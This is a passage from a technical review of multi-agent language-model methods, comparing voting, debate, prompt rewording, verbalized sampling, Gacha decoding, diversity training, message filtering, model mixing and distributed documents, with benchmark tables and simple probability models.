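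Independence probably doesn't explain the voting result with two agents. When two agents disagree, their vote is a tie. If a random choice breaks the tie, the pair's accuracy is the average of the two agents' accuracies, however correlated their errors are. Two different agents could then beat sixteen identical ones only if their individual answers were better, perhaps because their instructions were more helpful. Independence could explain more of the gain in larger groups.

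A smaller check with OpenAI models also suggests that the instructions improved individual answers. On four-option logic questions, identical copies of GPT-5 mini scored between 0 and 6 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, while copies with varied instructions scored 35 to 55 percent. A lack of diversity could hardly cause a score near zero, which usually comes from a problem with the prompt or with how the software reads answers.

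K* does not consistently track accuracy either. On the ARC science questions, varying the instructions raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised voting accuracy only from 81.3 to 81.5 percent. Mixing models raised K* only to 1.25 but raised accuracy to 83.8 percent. Yang and colleagues also find a weaker link between K* and accuracy on questions that depend mostly on knowledge.

### Why debate may add little to a vote

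Choi and colleagues argue mathematically that voting accounts for most of the benefit of multi-agent debate. In their model, each agent assigns a positive weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When an agent reads other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent's weights add up to A and it believes in the right answer with probability p, so that answer has weight pA. The agent reads m answers, its own included, each of which is right with probability p on average. It expects to add mp to the right answer's weight, and its expected new belief is

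(pA + mp) / (A + m) = p

The expected belief is the same after the round as before it, which makes the process a martingale. The belief can still change in any one debate. For example, an agent with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one starts with a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. After it reads five answers, its belief could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, but the average over many debates is 0.6.

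In this model, debate can make the final vote slightly less accurate. When five such agents, each right 60 percent of the time, vote independently, the majority is correct 68.3 percent of the time. If they instead answer, read all five answers, and then answer again, each is still right 60 percent of the time on average. But the first round shifts all their second answers in the same direction, so the majority is correct only 66.7 percent of the time.

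Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting beat debate with both models, but Qwen's gap came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and two rounds of debate scored 76. On the other six sets, both methods averaged about 73 percent. After five rounds of debate, Qwen's arithmetic score fell to 67 percent, well below a single agent's 81 percent. The martingale model doesn't readily explain so large a fall, so debate probably led some agents to abandon correct answers. Du and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5, for which debate clearly beat voting on arithmetic, so neither result is a reliable guide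 to debate in general.

### What the martingale proof leaves out

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true when identical agents all read one another. The proof also treats each message only as a vote for one answer. In the chest-of-gems example, an agent corrected itself after reading a sound calculation, but the proof's mathematical model can't represent why a sound calculation should persuade more than a faulty one. The proof therefore shows that counting other agents' answers doesn't help on average, but it can't show that reading their arguments doesn't help.

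Several later papers relax these assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents give more weight to confident answers. If agents are more confident when they are right, right answers gain more weight than wrong ones and the expected belief in the right answer rises. Because models often express high confidence in wrong answers, the researchers trained agents to report their confidence accurately and to take other agents' confidence into account. Their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions.

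Zhu and colleagues also start debates from a set of answers chosen for variety, which makes it more likely that at least one is right. Their proof that this helps assumes that debates succeed at least as often when they start with more distinct answers. That may not always be true, because choosing for variety discards how often each answer came up. If eight of ten candidate answers are A, one is B and one is C, a varied selection of three includes each answer once.

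*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the model, in which an agent assesses the arguments it has read. If training makes this critique favour the right answer, the expected belief in that answer rises during debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than any alternative. The two proofs are compatible because their assumptions differ. Yoa and colleagues have a lead agent answer first and consult another agent only when it is uncertain. They report accuracy similar to that of a full debate, using about 1.3 times as much computation as a single agent.

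In all of these models, debate helps because right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues measured how much this could help by preventing agents from changing a correct answer, which requires knowing the answers in advance. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9 percent, compared with about 71 percent for ordinary debate. A practical version, in which agents keep any answer that matches the majority, scored 75.2 percent, still slightly below a simple vote.

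### How much to trust a unanimous panel

Under independence, unanimity is strong evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous panel of K advisers is right on a two-option question:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

When nine independent advisers, each right with probability p = 0.7, all agree, their verdict is right 99.95 percent of the time. The nine agents that cast one shared vote on 40 percent of questions and vote independently on the rest are unanimously right on 30.4 percent of questions and unanimously wrong on 12.0 percent. Their unanimous verdicts are therefore right only 72 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single agent.

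Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 MNLI questions and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If the judges had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. The panel was still more accurate when all the judges agreed (90.9 percent) than when they did not (63.1 percent).

Copies of one model did far worse. After debate, Bertalanič and Fortuna's thirty Qwen agents agreed unanimously on 76 percent of the GPQA questions, and nearly two-thirds of those unanimous answers were wrong (48 percent of all the questions). The questions were very hard for so small a model, and a stronger one would be right more often, but nobody could have told from the number of agents that agreed that so many of the answers were wrong.

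A lack of disagreement can be a sign that advisers are not independent. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will take each side in about 61 percent of cases. A panel that splits much less often than independent advisers would probably shares errors, unless the questions are easy or the advisers differ in accuracy.

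If three copies of a model review a piece of software and all approve it, their approval should count as little more than one review, especially if they read the same files and had the same instructions. The same applies to copies that grade essays or advise on a diagnosis. A user can measure how much the agents' opinions depend on one another by giving them questions with known answers and calculating the correlations between their errors. Kohli's estimates became stable with about 200 questions. The test questions should resemble those the agents will face in use, since correlations differ between tasks.

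### Where repeated sampling still helps

Voting among copies of a model works when errors are random, meaning that the model usually finds the right answer but makes occasional mistakes that differ from one copy to the next. Choi and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much this varies between tasks. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least three of five independent agents would be right if every question were equally difficult.

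| Test | One agent | Vote among five | Three of five right under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 93.1% |

On arithmetic, the vote did even better than the figure for independent answers. Wrong answers can be scattered over many numbers, so two matching correct answers can beat three different wrong ones. On medical questions, voting gained less than one point, presumably because the model gave the same wrong answer in all five samples to many of the questions it missed.

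Giving one model different inputs can make its errors somewhat less alike. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers running on the same model identified members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. One received fixed examples, another examples from different points in time, and the third a sliding window of the recording. They were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, one point better than the best of them. Three independent classifiers with these accuracies would have reached about 94 percent, so the three probably shared many errors, although the paper describes the result as consistent with weak correlation.

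For a single question with no known answer, sampling the model a few times shows whether more samples are worthwhile. If the answers vary and one is somewhat more common than the others, more samples will show more reliably which answer the model gives most often. If nearly all the samples agree, more will almost certainly return the same answer, and only a different source of evidence can show whether it is right.

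## Getting different viewpoints out of one model

Someone with only one model can reword the prompt, ask for several answers at once, let an outside program choose among them, or retrain the model. Each option takes more resources than the one before. More variety is of little use if the answers get worse.

### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. They worded the request six ways and collected 50 responses per model each time. The plain prompt was "Write a metaphor about" the topic. Three others asked for a creative metaphor, an original one without clichés, or one from an unexpected domain. The fifth told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the sixth told it to consider which metaphor most models would produce and then do something else.

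One of their measures was effective rank. To calculate it, a program finds the independent directions in which the embeddings of a set of responses vary, computes each direction's share of the total variation, and puts these shares into the formula for the effective number of ideas.

The poet prompt raised the effective rank of all models' pooled responses from 43.7 to 120.2, averaged over the topics. But the effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels for the core idea of each response, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and this increase was not statistically significant.

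The two results can differ this much because effective rank depends on how evenly the variation is spread over the directions, not on how large it is. Like the Vendi score, it can therefore be higher for many differently worded versions of one idea than for a few distinct ideas. The topic of time had one of the highest effective ranks, although its metaphors were the most similar within each model.

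The ideas may have changed somewhat more than the count suggests. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the responses that the labeller could classify. However, the share it could not classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Those responses may contain unusual ideas or be too obscure to contain a clear one. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so it is unknown whether the rewordings made the responses worse. Anyone who tries a new wording can list the ideas before and after to check whether a higher embedding score reflects new ideas or only a change in style.

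Another option is to word each agent's prompt differently. In survey simulations, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, rephrased the question and moved the role description to a different part of the prompt, which gave 36 combinations. The distance between simulated and real respondents' answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra model calls. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had little effect. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) similarly describes adding a random word or sentence to the prompt, which made Gemma 3 4B give its rare answers more often and its most common ones less often.

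### Asking for several answers at once

Separate calls repeat one another partly because no call includes the answers from the others. When a model writes five answers in one response, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The same is true when a user asks for one joke and then another in the same conversation. This explains why the models in Jain and colleagues' study gave about five different answers when a single prompt asked for five, but fewer than two across five separate calls.

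*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can list only so many options before they become weak or redundant. Starting several shorter lists doesn't fully solve this, because separate lists can repeat one another just as separate answers do. A user can spot both problems by counting how many new ideas appear in the second half of a list or in a second list.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which adds probabilities to the list. The user asks the model for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numerical probability. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. The user can keep all five or have a program draw one, in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances.

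Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that post-training leads a model to give the most typical response to what the prompt requests. A model asked for a joke therefore tends to give one particular joke, but it tends to give a varied set when asked for a distribution of jokes. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a probability for naming each American state. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of training text.

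Verbalized sampling raised the mean cosine distance among responses to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level on poems, stories and jokes. For each kind of text, 30 people also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table gives their average ratings.

| Task | One answer per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
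| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounted for nearly all of the gain, but for stories it made almost no difference. Both kinds of list lowered the quality of the individual texts, though less in larger models. These models avoided the loss when the prompt also asked them to reason first, or when they produced the lists over several turns.

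Later tests cast doubt on whether the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares lists of up to 100 answers to simple questions that have many correct answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the correct answers with a plain request and 87.2 percent when the request also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with eight billion parameters covered 92.4 percent with the plain request and 93.8 percent with probabilities. The original verbalized sampling prompt did worse than either request, covering 77.6 percent with GPT-4o and 89.3 percent with the Llama model.

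Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 responses per prompt. For their creative tasks, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had used lists of five and collected 30 responses per prompt. A plain list is therefore the sensible starting point. Asking for probabilities is still useful for controlling how unusual the answers are, because lowering the probability threshold in the prompt made responses more varied.

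### Letting an outside program choose

A model can list many ideas but is bad at picking one at random. Geng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 list options for each decision that shapes a response. For open-ended chat prompts, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, was 10.61 when a random number generator picked from the lists and 5.34 when the model did, because the model favoured options near the middle.

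This suggests a simple procedure for a group of agents. Suppose five agents are to discuss whether a city should make its buses free.

1. In a single call, the model lists eight positions, each with its main reason.
2. Someone who knows the subject replaces unacceptable positions and duplicates.
3. A program shuffles the numbers 1 to 8 and deals out the first five, one to each agent.
4. Each agent writes the best case for its position before it reads anything from the others.

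If the shuffled order begins 6, 2, 8, 1, 5, the assignments might look like this.

| Agent | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No. 6: free outside rush hour | The buses have empty seats then |
| 2 | No. 2: keep fares and run more buses | Waiting costs riders more than the fare does |
| 3 | No. 8: a one-year trial on three routes | Nobody knows how many drivers would switch |
| 4 | No. 1: free for everyone | Poorer residents benefit without having to apply |
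| 5 | No. 5: free for people with low incomes | The money goes to those who struggle to pay |

Drawing positions at random without replacement guarantees that the five agents get five different ones. If each agent drew independently from five positions, the group would hold only 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 3.4, different positions on average. If the agents chose for themselves, with probabilities of 70, 15, 8, 5 and 2 percent for the five positions, the average would be about 2.2. The random draw also gives later groups a chance to discuss the three positions left over.

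Because the agents' positions are assigned, the number defending each side reflects the assignments and not the agents' opinions. The agents may also drift back to the answer the model usually gives as they write. To check for this, a reader who hasn't seen the assignments can try to identify the position each text defends. The list of positions may also be incomplete if a model wrote it. When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked models for essays that were as different as possible, each model still missed about half of the arguments that people had made.

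Gacha decoding, Geng and colleagues' full method, makes a series of such draws for each response. For a story about a dog, the model might first plan to choose a setting, a role for the dog and a narrator. It lists possible settings, and the random number generator picks one, say historical Japan. The model then lists roles that would suit a dog in historical Japan, and so on until the plan is complete. Making each list depend on the earlier draws improved the score, which fell from 10.61 to 7.96 when the model made each decision without regard to the others and to 7.61 when it listed complete plans instead.

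For these scores, Geng and colleagues counted only responses whose quality, as judged by a language model, exceeded 95 percent of the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. With 256 responses per chat prompt, Gacha decoding scored 7.1 times as high as ordinary sampling, and about 55 of its responses covered as much variety as 256 from plain lists. But each Gacha response requires several rounds of listing, so the method reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of responses, and may not reduce computation at all.

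Gacha decoding also works better with more capable models. Among five Qwen 3.5 models, those that followed instructions better tended to give less varied answers to chat prompts under ordinary sampling, but more varied ones with Gacha decoding. Very small models may be unable to produce good enough lists.

A related method, from *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), needs no outside program. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and derive its choice from it. For example, the characters in "k7Q" have the standard codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, so the model takes option 3 from a list numbered 0 to 4. The sum can be nearly random even if each character is somewhat predictable, provided the string is long enough and the model uses all of it.

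The test used DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many of eight responses differ in a way that matters to a user. The table also gives the benchmark's utility score, which combines novelty and quality.

| Method | Distinct responses out of eight | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Differently worded prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
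| Temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Random string | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The random string produced the most variety, but raising the temperature gave slightly higher utility with much less effort. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about eight billion parameters often can't carry out the calculation. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the random-string method reduced the NoveltyBench quality score of Qwen3-8B, a model of about that size, from 4.90 to 0.46 and did not make its responses more varied.

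### Changing the training

Retraining requires access to the model's weights, but afterwards the model can give varied answers without lists or dice. One approach, DivPO, changes the examples used for preference optimisation. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, scores their quality, and uses a rare, high-quality response as the preferred example and a common, low-quality one as the rejected example. This counteracts the raters' bias towards familiar text.

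Another approach adds a term for diversity to the reward in reinforcement learning. DARLING, for example, multiplies a response's quality by its diversity. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces a method called MoDA, which gives one model six numbered roles, with instructions as bare as "You are role 1". Each role answers the same prompt, and the response earns

reward = a × quality + b × gate × distance to the nearest other response − penalties

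where a and b are weights. The gate is 1 if the response meets a quality threshold, which depends on how the original model's responses to that prompt scored, and 0 otherwise. Using the nearest response prevents five near-duplicates from earning credit for one outlier. The penalties discourage shortcuts such as switching to another language. When the researchers rewarded only diversity, responses became more varied still, but the model's accuracy on standard tests collapsed when it answered in its roles.

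The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on NoveltyBench and on HypoBench, where the model proposes hypotheses to explain a set of data. Variety is the mean embedding distance between responses. The two benchmarks use different scales for quality scores.

| Method | NoveltyBench variety | NoveltyBench quality | HypoBench variety | HypoBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, reasoning off | 0.224 | 4.58 | 0.144 | 4.03 |
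| DARLING, reasoning off | 0.281 | 5.24 | 0.222 | 3.44 |
| DivPO, reasoning off | 0.380 | 4.87 | 0.198 | 3.89 |
| MoDA, reasoning off | 0.470 | 5.47 | 0.547 | 3.80 |
| Original model, reasoning on | 0.258 | 4.90 | 0.164 | 3.93 |
| DivPO, reasoning on | 0.327 | 5.06 | 0.162 | 3.89 |
| MoDA, reasoning on | 0.800 | 3.39 | 0.875 | 3.71 |

MoDA produced the most variety with little or no loss of quality when reasoning was off, but its quality on NoveltyBench fell by almost a third when reasoning was on. The distances of 0.8 and more also suggest that some of the responses may no longer answer the question. Responses to unrelated prompts were about that far apart in Jiang and colleagues' data, although they used a different embedding program.

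*Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA as better than every alternative in both quality and variety. In that comparison, quality means accuracy on seven standard tests, which the model took without a role. The test results show that the model kept its ordinary abilities, but not whether its varied responses were good.

Training can replace an old habit with a new one. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles named six different books, but these included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model seems to have become more likely to choose titles containing "night", and some of these books are doubtful answers to the question.

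Developers can also train for variety before the usual reinforcement learning begins. *PRISM* (2026) describes a model that learns to vary its samples on demand, so that it has more kinds of solution to learn from during later training in mathematics and programming. Starting from this model preserved variety that was lost when training began from the standard starting point.

Developers can fine-tune a model on many people's answers to the same questions to make its answers vary as much as people's do. Skobelev and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Before fine-tuning, three of their four models varied less than survey respondents did. With enough data, all four came close to the human level of variety on all three surveys.

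How much data is enough depends on the task, but a simple case shows why a few answers won't do. Suppose that people choose among three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so two people match with probability C = 0.38. If a model exactly copies the shares it sees in n people's answers, two of its responses match with an average probability of

C + (1 − C) / n

With ten answers, this figure is 0.44, which is 16 percent too high, because a small sample makes some answers look more popular than they are. With a hundred answers, the excess is less than 2 percent. A real model can also learn from similar questions, and its initial tendencies can make the figure too high or too low.

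A model can match the variety of people's answers without giving those answers in the same proportions. If it gave the three answers with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it would repeat itself exactly as often as people do, but its most common answer would differ from theirs. The developer should therefore also compare how common each answer is. This kind of fine-tuning also can't be done without enough human answers, which nobody has collected for most questions that people would want a group of agents to discuss.

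### Whether prompting is enough

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the remedy has to come from training. But Schaeffer's own experiment is weak evidence that prompting works, because the prompting it tested barely changed the number of ideas.

Gacha decoding produced large gains in diversity at comparable quality with models that had not been retrained for diversity, so these models could already produce many of the missing answers. Training can still help, though. MoDA's responses were 77 percent further apart than those of the original model given the same numbered roles. Jang and colleagues also think a lasting solution probably belongs in training, because their prompts leave the model as poor at random choice as before. They suggest rewarding groups of responses instead of single ones, but did not test this.

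Prompting a capable model is probably enough to give a group of agents varied starting positions. The builder controls every agent's prompt, so they can use one extra call to list positions and then assign them to the agents. Training is more useful when the model is too small to follow such a procedure, when its answers have to match a human population, or when several rounds of listing per response would take too much compute. How the two approaches compare on the same model is still unknown. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests MoDA against ordinary sampling and random strings but not against plain lists or Gacha decoding, and Geng and colleagues did not test any model trained for diversity.

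## Changing the group: filters, separate drafts, different models and different information

Besides writing the prompts, the designer of a group of agents can choose which messages the agents read, which answers start the discussion, which models take part and what information each agent has.

### Removing repeated messages

The hotel laundry example comes from the paper on S²-MAD, Zeng and colleagues' procedure for cutting repetition in debates.

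1. The agents form small groups and answer the question separately.
2. Before each later round, a program extracts the final answer from every message addressed to an agent. It discards messages whose answer matches the agent's own or one the agent has already received.
3. If any messages remain, the agent reads them and revises its answer. If none remain, it stays silent, which saves a call to the model.
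4. After two rounds, the groups exchange summaries, and the program filters these in the same way.
5. The debate ends when all the summaries agree. If the agents still disagree after the last round, a majority vote decides.

With the three laundry agents in one group, the filter would remove the three redundant messages out of six. If all three had answered 1,200, no agent would have received a message and the debate would have stopped after the first round.

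The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four tests, with the number of tokens per question, in thousands, in brackets. Both kinds of debate had five agents and four rounds.

| Test | One answer | Vote among 40 answers | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 92.8% (0.4) | 94.3% (15.2) | 93.3% (50.4) | 94.2% (2.8) |
| Competition mathematics | 73.0% (0.7) | 81.0% (27.9) | 78.7% (70.9) | 77.3% (11.2) |
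| General knowledge | 83.7% (0.4) | 88.4% (15.4) | 90.8% (61.7) | 88.1% (4.7) |
| Graduate science | 47.2% (2.2) | 53.0% (90.0) | 59.7% (109.6) | 60.8% (27.1) |

The largest saving was 94.5 percent, on school mathematics, where accuracy rose slightly. Zeng and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at under two points, but it was 2.7 points on general knowledge. The forty answers used for comparison also take many tokens. A filtered debate on school mathematics uses about as many tokens as seven single answers, and a vote among seven might do nearly as well.

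As the laundry example showed, the program would discard an item-by-item count along with the true duplicates, which may make the group less accurate. When Zeng and colleagues removed the filter in a test with GPT-3.5, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 85.6 to 87.6 percent, while the number of tokens nearly tripled. The discarded messages may have contained useful reasoning, or the agents may have benefited from knowing how many others held each answer. The program can also miss repetition when two agents word the same answer differently.

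Zeng and colleagues compared embeddings instead. With GPT-4o mini on competition mathematics, they discarded every message whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.40. Accuracy was 74.5 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for ordinary debate, and token use fell by 94.7 percent. However, most answers to the same question have a similarity far above 0.40, so this setting probably removes nearly every message. The procedure would then be mostly a vote among the first answers.

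*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the filter. It reads all the answers and the majority's choice, then lists the agents whose answers disagree most with one another and with the majority. A program forwards those agents' messages word for word, so the filter can't distort them. Each agent also sees the previous majority answer and a score for how confident the model was in each message.

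Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested groups of four agents on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over six tests, their debate method scored between 1.1 and 5.9 points higher than a majority vote among first answers, depending on the model. The comparison slightly favours debate because they report the better of two rounds, whereas the vote has only one result.

They also tried a filter that drops every message with a duplicate final answer, much as S²-MAD does. In four comparisons on arithmetic and formal logic, accuracy was 1.9 to 5.7 points lower than with the language model filter. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, but the consistent drop suggests that messages that reach the same answer by different reasoning are worth keeping.

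The method saves much less than S²-MAD. In groups of four it kept between 68 and 94 percent of the messages, and filtering made debates about 9 percent slower on average. Its main effect is to give minority answers more weight. In one arithmetic problem, two agents answered 117 and one correctly answered 124. The final answer was 117 in ordinary debate and 124 with the filter. The filter would also give more weight to a minority answer that was wrong.

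Filtering can't add a viewpoint that no agent has produced. If all three laundry agents count room by room, filtering can shorten their discussion but can't add the item-by-item count.

### Starting from more varied answers

Zhu and colleagues change the answers that start the debate. They sample ten answers from one model and keep five, picking one at a time whichever adds the most variety to the set. The table compares these with five answers sampled in the usual way.

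| Model | Distinct answers, ordinary | Distinct answers, chosen | At least one right, ordinary | At least one right, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.45 | 1.61 | 79% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | 74% | 90% |

The selection can include a right answer only if one of the ten samples was right, so the gain depends on generating five extra answers. For Qwen, the number of distinct answers rose by 0.16 per question and the share of questions with a right answer rose by 0.12. About three-quarters of the added answers would therefore have to be right, a surprisingly large share for answers that five ordinary samples had missed.

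Choosing varied starting answers beat ordinary debate in 15 of 16 comparisons, but beat a simple vote among five answers in only 11. On the full general knowledge test, it did worse than the vote with both models, scoring 74.3 percent against 76.4 with Qwen and 68.7 against 71.1 with Llama. A right starting answer helps only if the group then adopts it. Across about 26,600 debates per model, the correlation between the number of distinct starting answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

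Having agents write their first drafts separately is a weaker measure, because it allows the drafts to differ but doesn't ensure that they will. When Chen and colleagues tried it with research proposals, the final results were no more varied. Separate drafts are still useful to the designer, because they show what each agent wrote before the others influenced it.

### Mixing models

The usual argument for mixing models from different developers is that they make somewhat different mistakes and know somewhat different things. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a well-known method in which several models answer a question and another model, the aggregator, writes one response from their answers. With this method, a group of open models scored higher than GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares responses with reference answers.

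*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit came from having different models. The aggregator received either one answer from each of six models or six answers from the strongest of them. Its output won 59.1 percent of comparisons with the reference answers when it combined all six models' answers, and 65.7 percent when it used only the strongest model's. On their own, the six models had won between 25 and 53 percent, averaging 37, so using only the strongest raised the average win rate of the answers given to the aggregator by 16 points.

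They then tested three smaller models that specialised in general knowledge, mathematics and code. On each task, six answers from the best model for that task beat all 13 mixtures, but this approach requires knowing which model is best for each question. When the three kinds of question were combined, the best mixture scored 60.0 percent and six answers from the best all-round model scored 59.7 percent, so mixing models made little difference.

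Among about 70 combinations per task, groups with more varied answers still did better when their members' average accuracy was the same. However, a typical difference in accuracy mattered between 1.4 and 3.2 times as much as a typical difference in variety, so a weaker model has to add a lot of variety to be worth including. This is compatible with the earlier result in which two different agents beat sixteen identical ones, since the two agents' individual answers may also have been better.

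### Recognising the better answer

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that mixing pays only if the group can tell which answer is best. Let M be the average quality of the group's answers and O the average quality of its best answer to each question. If a selection method produces answers of average quality Q, its skill is

s = (Q − M) / (O − M)

A random choice has s = 0 and a perfect one has s = 1. If the best single model has quality μ, which lies between M and O, the mixed group does better when

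s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the best model's answers average 70 points, a mixed group's answers average 60, and the best answer in the group averages 80. To beat the best model, the selection method needs a skill above (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. With a skill of 0.3, the group scores only 66, so it would be better to use the best model alone.

This formula assumes that copies of one model give equally good answers, so selecting among them gains nothing. If the best of several copies' answers averages 74 instead of 70, selection helps the copies too, and the mixed group needs a skill above 10 / (20 − 4), or 0.625.

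Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea by giving groups of three agents 42 tasks, including coding, stories and policy questions. Judges compared each group's final response with a single response from Claude Opus. In the table, a tie counts as half a win. The original judges had also selected the winning response in the first two rows, so the last column gives results from two judges that took no part in the selection.

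| Group | How the group reached one response | Wins, original judges | Wins, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked one | 81% | 61% |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges picked one | 51% | 50% |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agents voted for one | 50% | 51% |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model merged all three | 18% | 31% |

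The same three models did well or badly depending on the last step. The mixed group's advantage is much smaller with independent judges, and it may not come from variety. The comparison was always with Opus, so a group would also win if the judges preferred the way GPT-5.4 or Gemini writes. A group that replaced GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku did even better, with 73 percent from the independent judges, but Maryanskyy and colleagues treat this unplanned comparison as exploratory.

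All 756 independent verdicts on the copies were ties, which is also odd because the tasks included stories and the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Merging can succeed, as in Li, Lin and colleagues' AlpacaEval comparison, where merged responses beat every contributing model. On mathematics and code, however, every mixture that included the specialist model scored below that model alone. The safer conclusion is that a designer should test the final step separately, because it can waste whatever variety the group has.

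### Giving agents different documents

Copies of one model can also differ in what they read. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, each with up to 30 documents. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini received the more relevant half of the documents, and a program distributed the rest so that each copy had some the others lacked. Each copy gave a probability with reasons, read the others' answers, and then revised its own.

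The table includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

| What the agents received | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Partly different documents, with discussion | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| The same documents, with discussion | 0.193 | 75.7% |
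| Partly different documents, without discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Partly different documents, sharing forecasts but no reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |

Agents need to share their reasons, because the others can't work out what was in a document they haven't read from a probability alone. It is less clear whether different documents are better than identical ones, since the difference in accuracy is only about eight questions. In a separate check, the same model averaged a Brier score of 0.189 over three runs with different documents, close to the 0.193 for identical ones.

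Li, Tao and colleagues also calculate how different documents should affect error correlation. If shared documents have weight w in each agent's error, private documents have weight 1 − w, and the two sources of error are independent and equally variable, the correlation is

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

With w = 0.5 the correlation is 0.5, and with only shared documents it is 1. When some documents differ, copies of one model would probably be more correlated than this, since they may misread different documents in the same way.

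Dividing information can also do serious harm. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses a type of task from social psychology called a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone has point to the wrong choice. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City has hotels and a bridge, that East Town has shelter and a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which can be reached by its driveway.

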